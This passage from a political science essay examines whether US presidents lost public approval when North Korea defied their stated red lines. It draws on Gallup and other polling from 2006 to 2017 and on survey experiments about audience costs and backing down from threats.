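| Third nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | Obama | 9–13 January | 13–18 February | 52 → 51 | 40 → 41 |
| First ICBM test, 4 July 2017 | Trump | 26 June–2 July | 3–9 July | 39 → 38 | 56 → 57 |
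| Second ICBM test, 28 July 2017 | Trump | 17–23 July | 31 July–6 August | 37 → 37 | 58 → 58 |
| Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | Trump | 28 August–3 September | 4–10 September | 36 → 37 | 59 → 57 |
| Third ICBM test, 29 November 2017 | Trump | 20–26 November | 4–10 December | 37 → 36 | 56 → 59 |

Approval never fell by more than one point. The second and third ICBM tests came in the middle of a polling week, so the table uses the next week's figure for each.

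The table does not include the nuclear tests of May 2009, January 2016 and September 2016, and the evidence on them is less precise. Gallup's *Obama Job Approval (Weekly)* puts Obama's rating between 54 and 59 percent in every week from mid-November 2016 until he left office. So the two tests in 2016 did not leave him unpopular, although he might have been slightly more popular without them.

The ICBM test of November 2017 is the best candidate for a penalty in the polls. Trump's disapproval rose by three points, and his approval fell two points to 35 percent in the week of the test. Gallup (2017) reported that his three-day average approval reached 33 percent on 1 December, tying the lowest of his term. But Michael Flynn, his former national security adviser, pleaded guilty that same day to lying to the FBI, and the Senate was about to pass a tax bill that more Americans disliked than liked.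 The polls can't separate the effects of these events from the effect of the missile test.

Other pollsters sometimes recorded much larger changes. Fox News had Bush at 41 percent in a poll on 27 and 28 June 2006 and at 36 percent two weeks later, after the missile launches. Gallup recorded a rise of three points over the same period. Explaining the five-point drop, John Gorman, who ran the Fox poll, blamed Iraq and did not mention North Korea. He said that Bush had gained support in June when an American airstrike killed the terrorist leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, and that weeks of "bloody footage" had since dashed the hopes this raised.

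The same thing happened in the summer of 2017. Trump's approval fell from 40 percent in a Quinnipiac poll dated 29 June to 33 percent in one dated 2 August, with both July missile tests in between (Quinnipiac University, 2025). But Quinnipiac had also had him at 34 percent on 7 June, so the late-June figure may have been unusually high. Gallup recorded a two-point fall over roughly the same period. In Ipsos' *President Trump's Approval is Now at 37%* (2017), his rating was two points higher on 2 August than a week earlier, and Americans ranked health care first more often than any other issue, at 23 percent. The Senate had rejected the Republicans' attempt to repeal Obama's health care law on 28 July, the day of the second missile test.

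### How large a loss the polls could detect

In a poll of 1,000 people with approval near 40 percent, the standard error from sampling is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points. The difference between two such polls has a standard error of about 2.2 points because both have sampling error. To distinguish a change in approval from sampling error by the usual 95 percent standard, the change must be about twice that, or at least 4.3 points.

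Even a real loss of 4.3 points would often go unnoticed, because random error would make the measured fall smaller than the real one about half the time. A president's loss would have to be about 6 points to be noticed four times out of five.

| Respondents in each poll | Smallest change that stands out | Real loss that would stand out four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Gallup on Bush in 2006) | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |
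| 3,500 (Gallup's weekly averages) | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 45,000 (a month of the largest online tracking poll) | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

These figures assume simple random samples. Gallup puts the margin of error for its weekly averages at 2 points, slightly more than the simple formula gives, so a change in those averages would need to be closer to 3 points to exceed sampling error. The comparisons for Trump are therefore much more informative than those for Bush.

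Presidents' ratings also move for reasons that have nothing to do with North Korea. Gallup published 30 readings of Bush's approval in 2006, and his rating moved by 3 points or more in 14 of the 29 intervals between them. His 3-point rise after the July missile launches is therefore weak evidence that the launches helped him, just as a 3-point fall would have been weak evidence that they hurt him.

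Bush had ruled out the July 2006 launch just beforehand, whereas Obama made no comparable commitment shortly before the February 2013 test, so the theory predicts a larger loss of approval for Bush. Instead, his approval rose by 3 points and Obama's fell by 1. But the comparison combines the sampling error of four polls, so the two changes would have to differ by nearly 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison could reveal a severe penalty for breaking an explicit commitment but would probably miss a moderate one.

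### October 2006

Bush's Gallup approval rating fell from 44 percent in mid-September to 37 percent in October, but the whole fall came before North Korea's first nuclear test. Carroll (2006), in *Bush Job Approval at 37%*, reported the lower figure from interviews on 6 to 8 October, and North Korea carried out the test late on the evening of 8 October, Washington time. Monthly figures alone could therefore give the false impression that the test badly damaged Bush.

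Carroll's figures suggest that Bush had lost support over Iraq and terrorism. Between August and early October, approval of his handling of Iraq fell from 36 to 30 percent, and approval of his handling of terrorism fell from 55 to 46 percent. The terrorism rating had been unusually high in August, just after the British government foiled a plot to blow up airliners. Approval of his handling of the economy barely changed. Most of the September loss was among Republicans, whose approval of Bush dropped by nine points.

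Bush's rating was again 37 percent in Gallup's next two polls, on 9 to 12 October and 20 to 22 October, and 38 percent just before the midterm elections of 7 November. It fell to 33 percent only after his party had lost both houses of Congress, and was back at 38 percent by 8 to 10 December (Gallup 2006). His rating had averaged 36 percent since October, compared with 40 percent over the summer. That four-point gap partly reflects the September decline and the dip after the election, so it does not measure the nuclear test's effect on his rating.

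Pew's results were similar. *Congressional Race Unchanged After Foley's Resignation* put Bush's approval at 37 percent in interviews from 21 September to 4 October. *Democrats Hold Double-Digit Lead in Competitive Districts* (2006) put it at 38 percent in a survey from 17 to 22 October and called his ratings "basically unchanged since June". Among independent voters, his rating rose from 27 percent in September to 35 percent in early November, according to a Pew chart.

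Voters' intentions for Congress hardly moved either. ABC News (2006) shows the Democrats ahead by 54 to 41 percent among registered voters on 8 October and by the same margin on 22 October. Their lead then narrowed to 53 to 43 percent by 4 November. If voters blamed Bush for the nuclear test, too few of them turned against Republican candidates for ABC's polls to detect.

A sex scandal makes the polls from this period harder to interpret. Mark Foley, a Republican congressman, had resigned at the end of September over sexually explicit messages to teenagers who worked in Congress. CNN's *U.S. Intel Trying to Verify NK Nuke Test Claim* (2006), broadcast the day after the test, also reported that the scandal was moving polls in the Democrats' favor. Pew had found no such effect. The Democrats led by 51 to 38 percent in its interviews before the story broke and by 50 to 37 percent in the days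 after Foley resigned.

The Iraq war and the Foley scandal could both help explain why Bush and his party were already doing badly when North Korea tested its bomb, but neither explains well why his approval did not fall afterwards. To hide a loss caused by the test, other news would have had to improve his standing at the same time, and the news from Iraq did not. In Pew's surveys, 58 percent of Americans thought the war was going badly just before the test, and 59 percent thought so two weeks after it. Better views of the economy could have helped him, but they came too late to explain the October figures, since only 33 percent rated the economy as excellent or good in mid-October, slightly fewer than the month before.

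The Pew Research Center found that 45 percent of Americans followed the test very closely, compared with 42 percent for events in Iraq and 26 percent for Foley's resignation. Yet registered voters thought the Republicans would deal better with North Korea than the Democrats, by 40 to 35 percent, according to Pew's full report. On Iraq, the same voters preferred the Democrats by 40 to 35 percent. Voters had evidently not concluded that the president's party was the wrong one to handle North Korea, even though the country had just exploded a bomb that he had said he would not tolerate. The Republicans' lead partly reflects their general advantage on security, and it might have been larger without the test.

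In *What Was -- and Wasn't on the Public's Mind*, a review of the year for Pew, Allen and Doherty (2006) listed North Korea's nuclear test among the stories Americans had followed most closely, but not among the year's ten most important public-opinion stories. Those included Iraq, gasoline prices and the proposed sale of port operations to a Dubai company. According to Allen and Doherty, the ports deal drove Bush's approval down to 33 percent in March, so a foreign story could hurt him that year.

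### Ratings for handling North Korea

Approval of a president's handling of North Korea should change more than his overall approval when North Korea crosses a US red line, because respondents aren't also judging him on the economy or health care. Pollsters have asked about it less often, so polls from both just before and just after a test are usually unavailable. The existing polls still show that the public often approved of how presidents handled North Korea while its weapons program advanced.

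In June 2009, weeks after North Korea's second nuclear test, the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of Americans approved of Obama's handling of the situation, 23 percent disapproved and 26 percent had no opinion. Republicans were almost evenly split, with 36 percent approving and 38 percent disapproving. Pew noted that Obama's ratings were fairly similar to those of Bush in early 2003 and Clinton in June 1994. All three surveys took place during confrontations with North Korea, and each found the public more satisfied than one would expect if it were angry about broken commitments.

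Trump did worse in 2017. In May, before the ICBM tests, 44 percent of voters approved of his handling of North Korea and 48 percent disapproved, according to Quinnipiac University (2018). In a poll HuffPost reported in August, 37 percent of Americans approved and 40 percent disapproved. In the same poll, 37 percent approved of his "fire and fury" statement and 48 percent disapproved. Another 2017 poll, by AP-NORC, found that 36 percent approved of his handling of North Korea and 63 percent disapproved.

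The HuffPost result suggests a different penalty. Leaders can lose support for having threatened force at all, which political scientists call a belligerence cost. A voter who disliked the "fire and fury" threat in August 2017 was unlikely to want Trump to carry it out in September. At least some of his low rating on North Korea therefore reflected fear of what he might do, and he could have reduced that fear by backing down.

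Trump's later ratings support this. In January 2017 he had said that a North Korean weapon able to reach America "won't happen". North Korea kept building one, but negotiating with its government raised his approval on the issue. MPR News' *Poll* (2018) reported that approval of his handling of North Korea in the AP-NORC polls rose from 34 percent in October 2017 to 42 percent in March 2018 and 55 percent in June, after he had met Kim Jong Un. North Korea still had its weapons, and most Americans did not think Kim was serious about addressing international concerns about them. In April, 73 percent of voters had told Quinnipiac that North Korea would not give them up.

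That gain also allows a rough estimate of how much North Korea affected a president's overall approval. Trump's weekly Gallup ratings averaged 36.5 percent in October 2017 and 42.5 percent in June 2018, a rise of 6 points. If the whole rise came from North Korea, each point he gained on the issue added about 0.3 points to his overall approval. A crossing that lowered his rating on North Korea by 10 points would then have lowered his overall approval by about 3 points, a drop that a pair of ordinary polls would probably not detect. The true effect is likely to be smaller, because the economy and a tax cut may also have helped him. Quinnipiac had his overall approval at only 39 percent in late April 2018, when voters already rated him positively on North Korea.

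A president's general popularity may also shape how people rate his handling of North Korea. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported after the sixth nuclear test, more than eight in ten Republicans trusted Trump to handle North Korea, while mistrust was concentrated among Democrats and independents (Michigan Public, 2017). Chris Jackson of Ipsos said that the partisan split "matches almost exactly what we see in Trump's approval rating". Many respondents seem to have answered according to whether they liked Trump. This makes the issue rating less useful for testing whether unenforced statements hurt a president, since his supporters may forgive a broken commitment that they would condemn in an opponent.

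### North Korea as an election issue

A president whose approval rating didn't suffer could still lose votes if enough people cared about North Korea when they voted, but very few seem to have done so. In July 2006, just after the missile launches, Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Only 2 percent mentioned North Korea, according to Gallup's *Americans Favor Diplomacy With North Korea, Not Military Action* (2006), even though this was one of the biggest North Korean news stories of the decade and Bush had called the launch unacceptable.

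When asked what the United States should do about the missile tests, 72 percent of respondents chose diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, 9 percent chose air or missile strikes, and 3 percent chose an invasion. Bush went to the Security Council, as most people apparently wanted. Before the launch, however, 51 percent of voters in the Fox poll had favored blowing up the missile and 35 percent had favored diplomacy. The questions differ, since destroying one missile is a smaller step than attacking a country. Even so, Bush might have expected his ratings to suffer for ignoring what half the electorate preferred, but Gallup's ratings show no sign of this.

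Just before the October 2006 test, Pew asked voters who put national issues ahead of local ones to choose the two most important to their vote for Congress. Iraq came first with 51 percent, followed by terrorism (37 percent), the economy (35 percent) and health care (31 percent). After the test, 45 percent of all registered voters ranked Iraq first or second among six issues. These results show which issues dominated the campaign, but not how many voters had North Korea in mind, because neither survey included it among the six issues.

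The exit polls for the main television networks have the same limitation. Respondents choose the most important issue from a short list, which never included North Korea in the elections below.

| Election | Issues voters chose as most important |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Moral values 22%, economy 20%, terrorism 19%, Iraq 15% |
| 2012 | Economy 59%, health care 18%, budget deficit 15%, foreign policy 5% |
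| 2016 | Economy 52%, terrorism 18%, foreign policy 13%, immigration 13% |
| 2018 | Health care 41%, immigration 23%, economy 22%, gun policy 10% |
| 2020 | Economy 35%, racial inequality 20%, coronavirus 17%, crime 11%, health care 11% |
| 2024 | State of democracy 34%, economy 32%, abortion 14%, immigration 11%, foreign policy 4% |

The foreign policy answers put a rough upper limit on the votes that North Korea could have lost a president. In 2012, three years after the second nuclear test, only 5 percent of voters chose foreign policy as the most important issue, and that category also covered Iran, Afghanistan, China and everything else abroad. If one in ten of those voters had turned against Obama over North Korea, he would have lost half a percent of the vote in an election he won by almost four points. In 2018 and 2020 the list had no foreign policy option, which suggests that the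 pollsters expected few voters to choose it.

Election results are weak evidence of how much an unenforced statement hurts a president. Bush won re-election in 2004 after telling the country that he would not tolerate weapons North Korea already had, and his party lost Congress in 2006, a month after the first North Korean nuclear test. Dawn reported that Democrats led 52 to 37 percent in a Wall Street Journal/NBC News poll before the midterms because voters blamed Republicans for mismanaging the war in Iraq. The report also suggested that North Korea's recent agreement to return to talks might help Bush's party. The 2006 defeat is therefore poor evidence that voters punished Bush over North Korea.

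### Credibility with North Korea and US allies

A president might lose nothing at home and still leave his country with a reputation for not meaning what it says. This would not be an audience cost, since it would come from foreigners, but it could make later American threats less effective. North Korea's government speaks as if American declarations do not matter. In June 2026 Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior official, called the American goal of denuclearization an "anachronistic dream" and said that "no one will be bound by the U.S. unilateral rhetoric" (Kim, 2026, *North Korea calls the US push for its denuclearization 'anachronistic dream'*). She also said that North Korea would steadily expand its arsenal in response to US-led threats.

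Her statement is weak evidence of what North Korean leaders privately believe, since they would have reason to sound defiant in public even if they feared an attack. She was also disputing whether the United States could decide North Korea's nuclear status, not whether it would retaliate for an invasion. North Korea has crossed the American line on nuclear weapons many times but has never defied Clinton's 1993 warning against invading the South. Its leaders may well dismiss the first commitment but take the second seriously.

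Scholars disagree about whether backing down damages a country's credibility. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that governments tend to attribute behavior they dislike to the other side's character and behavior they welcome to its circumstances. North Korea presumably welcomed American restraint, so on Mercer's account it would conclude that the artillery aimed at Seoul had left the Americans no good option, and would not expect them to back down in different circumstances.

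Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), which studied how governments assessed their opponents before the Second World War, during the Berlin crises and in the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that they paid little attention to whether an opponent had kept its word in the past, and looked instead at whether it had the power to carry out the present threat and enough at stake to want to. This fits North Korea well, since the danger to Seoul made any threat to attack the North's nuclear program hard to believe from the start. A threat to defend Seoul against invasion is much easier to believe, because American soldiers are stationed in South Korea and the city would already be under attack.

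Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged this view in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). Using statistics on many international disputes, they found that countries that had backed down before were more likely to face new challenges. They also argued that studying crises already under way misses much of the effect of reputation, which is a serious problem for Press's case studies. Opponents may never start a crisis with a government known for standing firm, and the crises that do occur are those in which reputation had already failed to deter the challenger.

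The American record on North Korea can't settle the dispute. If North Korea kept testing because earlier tests had gone unpunished, that would support Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo. But each test also improved an arsenal that made attacking North Korea more dangerous, so Press would expect the same behavior even if its leaders had forgotten every previous American statement. A better test would be an American commitment whose military risks stayed the same while the United States left more and more statements unenforced. North Korea's behavior toward the South doesn't provide that test, because its nuclear weapons have changed the risks there too.

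Allies might react differently. In a survey the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published in 2022, 71 percent of South Koreans favored their country having its own nuclear weapons. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said publicly that the country might build them if the threat from the North grew. That April the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. Japan's government had decided in December 2022 to acquire missiles that could strike bases in other countries.

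Other explanations for all this are at least as good as the idea that Seoul and Tokyo had stopped believing American statements. South Koreans who want a bomb also cite national prestige and threats from countries other than North Korea. Japan was responding to China as well. North Korea's ICBMs also gave both allies a new reason to worry. Defending Seoul today might risk a nuclear attack on an American city, which it would not have done in 2003. South Koreans could therefore doubt that a president would defend them even if no president had ever called a North Korean bomb unacceptable.

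The allies also had little reason to resent the lack of enforcement. South Korea's president joined Bush in 2005 in promising to use peaceful means, and a war would have exposed both allies to North Korean missiles. They wanted the United States to keep its promise to defend them, which it could do without attacking North Korea to stop a test. North Korea's arsenal has made them doubt American protection, but it is much less clear that presidents' statements about it did.

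### No cost, a small cost or a hidden one

If approval does not fall after a crossing, the president may have lost no support, lost too little for the polls to detect, or lost support that another event offset. The first two are hard to tell apart in any single case, but combining the cases helps. The seven changes in approval in the table average a rise of 0.1 points, with a sampling error of a little over 1 point either way. An average immediate loss of more than about 1.5 points is therefore unlikely unless something else was pushing approval up.

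If Fox replaces Gallup for July 2006, and Quinnipiac replaces it for the two tests of July 2017, the average becomes a loss of nearly 2 points for each crossing. This calculation is deliberately unfair to the presidents, because it uses the polls with the largest falls and attributes all of those falls to North Korea. Even so, the loss is far smaller than Carroll's seven-point drop between mid-September and early October 2006, which came before the first nuclear test.

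A much larger survey, by SurveyMonkey (2017), interviewed more than 45,000 people a month about Trump in the second half of 2017. His weekly approval stayed between 39 and 41 percent from late July until the last weeks of December, a period that includes the second and third ICBM tests and the sixth nuclear test. A lasting loss of 3 points after any of these tests should have been visible. Large samples do not remove errors caused by who agrees to answer, but those errors would have to change just as approval fell to hide the drop.

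A loss of a point or two could still matter in a close election. In 2016 the Democrats lost the presidency by losing Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, each by less than one percentage point. But a loss of a point or two, even if real, could not have made a threat of war with North Korea believable.

Polls taken days after North Korea crossed a US red line could also miss a penalty that built up slowly. Obama's approval fell from the middle or upper 50s at the start of 2013 to an average of 41 percent in December, according to Gallup's *Obama's Job Approval Declined Steadily Throughout 2013*. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb that February, but Gallup described January and February as bright months for Obama and dated a three-point fall to March, when automatic spending cuts took effect. The botched launch of his health insurance website followed in the autumn. That decline could include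 a small delayed loss over North Korea, but polls would not be able to separate it from the effects of other events.

A hidden audience cost is more plausible if the crossing itself also won the president support. Americans often rally behind a president during a foreign crisis, as they did at first when Iranian students took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. CBS News' *The Latest Poll*, written as news of the October 2006 test broke, noted that a turn toward national security might be expected to help the Republicans. Suppose the test made 4 percent of Americans rally to Bush while another 4 percent turned against him for failing to prevent what he had ruled out. His approval would have stayed at 37 percent, as Gallup found.

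Unrelated good news is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would have had to arrive at the right time after every crossing. A rally around the president could explain it, because the same missile or bomb test would cause both the gain in approval and the loss. Approval polls cannot separate the two, since everyone who answered them was living through the same test after the same presidential statement. To isolate the penalty, researchers need to compare people who learn of the same event, only some of whom have been told that the president threatened to stop it.

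## How voters judge a leader who backs down

Survey experiments make that comparison with an invented crisis. Everyone reads about the same event, but only a random half read that the president had threatened to stop it. All then rate the president. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, so the difference between their ratings is the audience cost. The method also avoids the selection effect, because the researcher decides which presidents bluff.

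### The standard experiment

Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford University, ran the experiment that most later researchers have adapted. He surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults in 2004 and published the results in 2007 (Tomz 2009, *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*). Respondents read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbor. Tomz randomly varied the invader's strength, motives and form of government, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and the American economy, so that no single detail would drive the result. In one version the president stayed out, and in the other he threatened to use force but did not. Both versions ended with the invader in control of its neighbor.

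Of the people who read that the president stayed out, 33 percent disapproved of how he had handled the situation, compared with 49 percent of those who read about the empty threat. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 22. Some scholars had expected no penalty, because voters might see bluffing as a sensible tactic, and others had expected voters to reward a president for trying before he gave in.

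Forty-nine percent disapproved of the president who bluffed, but 33 percent also disapproved of a president who had made no threat, so about two thirds of the bluffing president's disapproval had nothing to do with his threat. An ordinary poll after a real crisis would show only the 49 percent, and a critic could easily mistake all of it for punishment of the bluff.

In other experiments, Tomz found that the penalty grew with the level of military escalation, and that it arose partly because people worried about the country's reputation. But according to Trager and Vavreck, the penalty in his data was larger only once fighting had begun, not when the president added a show of force to his words. If that is right, American military exercises near North Korea did little to increase the penalty for backing down.

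### "Will not tolerate"

Trager and Vavreck tested the phrase "will not tolerate," which is very close to one Bush had used about North Korea. They ran their experiment on 10,400 Americans after the November 2006 elections, weeks after North Korea's first nuclear test. In their story, a foreign government massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbor and then invaded. Some respondents read that the president had said the United States would stay out. Others read that he had said it "will not tolerate" the invasion, or that the US military would protect the smaller country. In every version, he sent no troops.

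| What the president said before doing nothing | Approve (%) | Disapprove (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | 40 | 25 |
| The United States would not tolerate the invasion | 25 | 46 |
| The US military would protect the smaller country | 16 | 61 |

Backing down lowered the president's approval by 15 points after the vague phrase and by 24 after the specific promise. Vagueness reduced the penalty by more than a third but left most of it in place. Taken at face value, this experiment implies that Bush should have lost a good deal of support on the issue when North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

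The fictional president, however, was speaking about a single, imminent act that everyone could see when it happened. Bush's 2003 statement ruled out weapons that North Korea probably already had, and more than three years passed before a test made the failure obvious. The fictional president's failure was also more complete, because it ended with a country lost to foreign occupation, while North Korea set off an underground explosion and remained at peace with its neighbors.

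In October 2008 Trager and Vavreck gave another 2,500 people a version in which the president sometimes went to war. Approval was 35 percent for a president who stayed out and 24 percent for one who promised military protection and then did nothing. It was 40 percent for a president who kept the promise, lost 4,000 American troops and failed to drive out the invader, and 55 percent for one who lost as many troops but won.

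The penalty for backing down from the same promise was thus 24 points in one experiment and 11 in the other. Trager and Vavreck attribute such differences to small changes in how they described the situation, and they caution against comparing the two sets of figures. If such changes can alter the result that much, the experiments are better evidence that a penalty exists than of its size in a real crisis.

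Trager and Vavreck concluded that a president who has made a specific promise may do better with voters by fighting a losing war than by breaking the promise. That would make American threats very believable, but the result does not transfer to Korea because respondents did not judge a president who had started a war as destructive as one with North Korea could be. The losing war in their survey killed 4,000 Americans and left the invader in place.

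### What voters object to

Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that the usual comparison mixes two penalties voters may impose for an empty threat. The belligerence cost is the penalty for threatening force at all. The inconsistency cost is the penalty for the gap between a leader's words and deeds, and is what audience-cost theorists normally have in mind.

Suppose 60 percent of voters approve of a president who says nothing and stays out. If he threatens war, his approval falls to 52 percent, because some voters dislike such threats. When he backs down, it falls again, to 40 percent. The standard experiment would measure an audience cost of 20 points, although the threat itself caused 8 of them.

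Only the other 12 points can give the president a reason to carry out a threat. The belligerence cost resembles a sunk cost, because he incurs it as soon as he speaks and going to war does not win those voters back. Public disapproval of Trump's "fire and fury" statement therefore gave him no reason to attack North Korea, so it did not give North Korea more reason to believe the threat.

Nomikos and Sambanis (2019) argued in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* that earlier experiments had also measured disapproval of leaders who seemed incompetent because the outcome looked like a failure. In principle, the standard design should remove this effect, because the crisis ends equally badly whether the president stays out or makes a threat and backs down. But respondents know very little about the crisis and have to guess at the rest. They might assume that a president who stayed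 out had a good reason, and that one who threatened and retreated had misjudged the enemy. The difference in approval would then partly reflect different beliefs about the two presidents' competence.

To control those guesses, Nomikos and Sambanis told respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When success looked likely, staying out became less popular, and the gap between staying out and backing down narrowed. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, reported that incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

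American respondents also judged the leader of a named foreign country. They disapproved of leaders who backed down, whatever their nationality. This is hard to explain if people punish empty threats out of concern for their own nation's reputation. The audience cost was smaller for foreign leaders, but almost entirely because respondents thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out than of American leaders who did.

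This is good evidence that national reputation is not voters' main motive, but weaker evidence against audience costs themselves. Someone who dislikes empty threats from any politician will also dislike them from the president. Losing that voter matters to the president whether the voter was thinking of the nation's honor or just dislikes people who don't do what they say.

If voters dislike inconsistency in general, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy and colleagues (2015) compared this "backing in" with the usual "backing out" and found a penalty for both, though the penalty for backing out was larger. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a replication from July and August 2021 that also found a penalty for backing out but found none for backing in.

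If the replication is right, voters object to something besides inconsistency, since a president who breaks a promise not to fight is just as inconsistent as one who breaks a promise to fight. Voters may see backing out as a failure, as Nomikos and Sambanis would expect. The United States was also leaving Afghanistan that summer, which could have made retreat look especially bad.

The result bears on Bush's declaration of November 2005, which said that a nuclear-armed North Korea would not be tolerated and that the issue should be resolved peacefully. Voters might have punished him for tolerating a nuclear-armed North Korea but not for resorting to force. If so, giving his assurance of peace in public would have given North Korea little extra reason to believe it.

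The penalty also varies among voters. Nomikos cites work by Kertzer and Brutger showing that liberals are less likely than conservatives to care about inconsistency, and other research finding that women systematically preferred more peaceful options than men did. A Republican president who abandons a threat may therefore offend the people he most depends on, while many of Obama's supporters would have cared less.

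### Excuses, substitutes and party

Presidents who did not attack after a North Korean test usually responded in some other way, and they had reasons to give for not attacking. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that voters punish a president less for backing down if he explains that new information changed his mind. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that a president could also reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Their experiment took place during the transition from Obama to Trump, and even Democrats accepted this justification from Trump.

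Trager and Vavreck had tested a similar justification. Their fictional president said that using force was not in American interests at the time and that he would use diplomatic leverage to make the invader withdraw, but his approval was no better than if he had given no explanation. The two justifications are so alike that the different results probably come from the scenarios around them or from who answered. We therefore cannot assume that explaining a broken threat will protect a president's approval.

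For a president who backed down over North Korea, the national interest was a much better excuse than new information. Avoiding a war that could destroy an ally's capital is an obvious reason for restraint, and voters could think of it without the president explaining it. New information would have been a poor excuse because every president knew about the artillery aimed at Seoul before he made his statements.

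In *Backing up, not backing down*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) found that a leader can reduce the penalty for not carrying out a threat by taking a different action instead of doing nothing. His scenario matches the North Korean record better than the standard experiment does, because UN sanctions followed most of the nuclear tests. The sanctions may have persuaded many voters that the president had responded, but they would have been less persuasive to a voter who took "will not be tolerated" to mean that the weapons would be gone.

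A president's party seems to make little difference to the audience cost itself. Evers and colleagues randomly described the leader as Trump, Obama or simply "The President", and found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. Trager and Vavreck also found no party effect on the basic audience cost.

The experiments measure changes in approval rather than its level, so their results can coexist with the wide partisan split over Trump's handling of North Korea in 2017. If approval falls from 85 to 70 percent among a president's supporters and from 25 to 10 percent among his opponents, the audience cost is 15 points in both groups, and the gap between them is still 60 points.

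Party matters more when voters judge the choice between war and peace. In Trager and Vavreck's second experiment, 65 percent of independents disapproved of a Democratic president who stayed out of the conflict, compared with 23 percent for a Republican. After a lost war, 37 percent disapproved of the Democrat and 63 percent of the Republican. Trager and Vavreck argue that voters expect Democrats to be reluctant to fight and Republicans to be eager, so they find a choice more convincing when it goes against type. The figures for staying out come from only 47 independents, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

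Their theory would help explain why Trump gained approval on North Korea when he met Kim in 2018. As a Republican who had recently threatened "fire and fury", he could negotiate without many voters concluding that he was soft. Under the same theory, Clinton and Obama would have run a greater political risk by showing restraint, although Obama's rating on North Korea was good after the 2009 test.

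The opposition party in Congress could have raised or lowered that risk. In the 2006 experiment, support from congressional Republicans raised approval of a Democratic president who stayed out by 9 points, while support from congressional Democrats raised approval of a Republican president who stayed out by only 2.

### Whether Americans wanted a war with North Korea

Nomikos applied his findings to North Korea. He argued that voters judge a leader mainly by competence, which he defined as the ability to achieve the outcome voters prefer or expect. Large majorities of Americans would rather avoid a conflict with a nuclear-armed North Korea, so a president who threatens force and then backs down has given them the outcome they wanted and looks no less competent than if he had never made the threat. Because North Korea's leaders know this, they can ignore such threats.

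The argument depends on Americans not wanting a war, but Nomikos cited no poll about North Korea to show this. In *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (2019), Haworth, Sagan and Valentino tested public attitudes with scenarios of an American attack, varying features such as the weapons used and the number of North Koreans expected to die. Most respondents did not want a preventive strike, but about a third did, and a higher expected death toll did little to reduce that share.

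Nomikos's premise is therefore broadly right, though a third of the country is a large exception. Only 12 percent had chosen force in Gallup's poll after the July 2006 missile launches. The difference may come from the questions, because respondents who can choose diplomacy from a list have an easy alternative to force, while those who read a detailed military scenario have to consider an attack that might work.

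The Harris Poll's *U.S. Attitudes toward U.S. Relationships with North Korea and China* (2026), an online survey of 2,085 adults on 13 to 15 January, found that 69 percent agreed that the president should offer to meet North Korea's leader, while 18 percent disagreed. Support for offering a meeting has stayed between 68 and 70 percent since 2023, under both Biden and Trump, so it does not seem to depend on who is president. Support for offering diplomatic and economic incentives in exchange for steps toward denuclearization rose from 58 percent in 2023 to 65 percent in 2026.

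The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that campaigns for engagement with North Korea, commissioned the poll, and some of the questions favor its position. Respondents rated a list of diplomatic steps that included no military option. A question about ending the Korean War included the statement that the United States was the first to violate the armistice. The questions on meetings and incentives are more neutral, but people often agree with reasonable-sounding proposals when a survey offers no alternative.

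The poll also doesn't show that Americans oppose force, since someone can support an offer of talks and still want a strike if the talks fail. Respondents opposed cutting funds for the US military presence in South Korea by 46 to 36 percent, so many of those who favor diplomacy also want troops there. Sixty-five percent thought sanctions are effective at bringing countries to the negotiating table, so a president who imposes them may not look as if he has backed down.

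A harder problem for Nomikos is that most Americans would like to avoid a war, but the support for incentives suggests that most would also like North Korea to give up its weapons. A president who keeps the peace while the arsenal grows has achieved only the first goal, so by Nomikos's definition he may look incompetent, even to voters who would have opposed a strike.

That loss is not necessarily an audience cost, because a president who had never mentioned North Korea would have faced the same arsenal. It is one only if the statement made the failure look worse. Trump's "It won't happen!" could have done so by leading some voters to think he had a way to stop the missiles. "Unacceptable" is a weaker promise and would probably raise expectations less. None of the experiments has measured how much a particular phrase changes people's expectations, although Nomikos's theory depends on such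 changes.

Voters may also have reason to punish a bluff that ended in the outcome they wanted. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* presents a formal model in which citizens care only about policy outcomes, not about consistency for its own sake. Their best strategy is still always to punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. The punishment need not depend on their earlier views about war. In the school example, a parent who never wanted teachers to confiscate phones could still think less of a principal who announces rules and drops them, because the principal may also drop a rule the parent cares about.

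The model describes how citizens should behave to control their leaders, not how Americans do behave. But it shows that Nomikos's conclusion requires more than public opposition to war. It also requires the assumption that voters judge each crisis by its result, without asking what sort of leader would make such a threat.

### What politicians and adversaries expect

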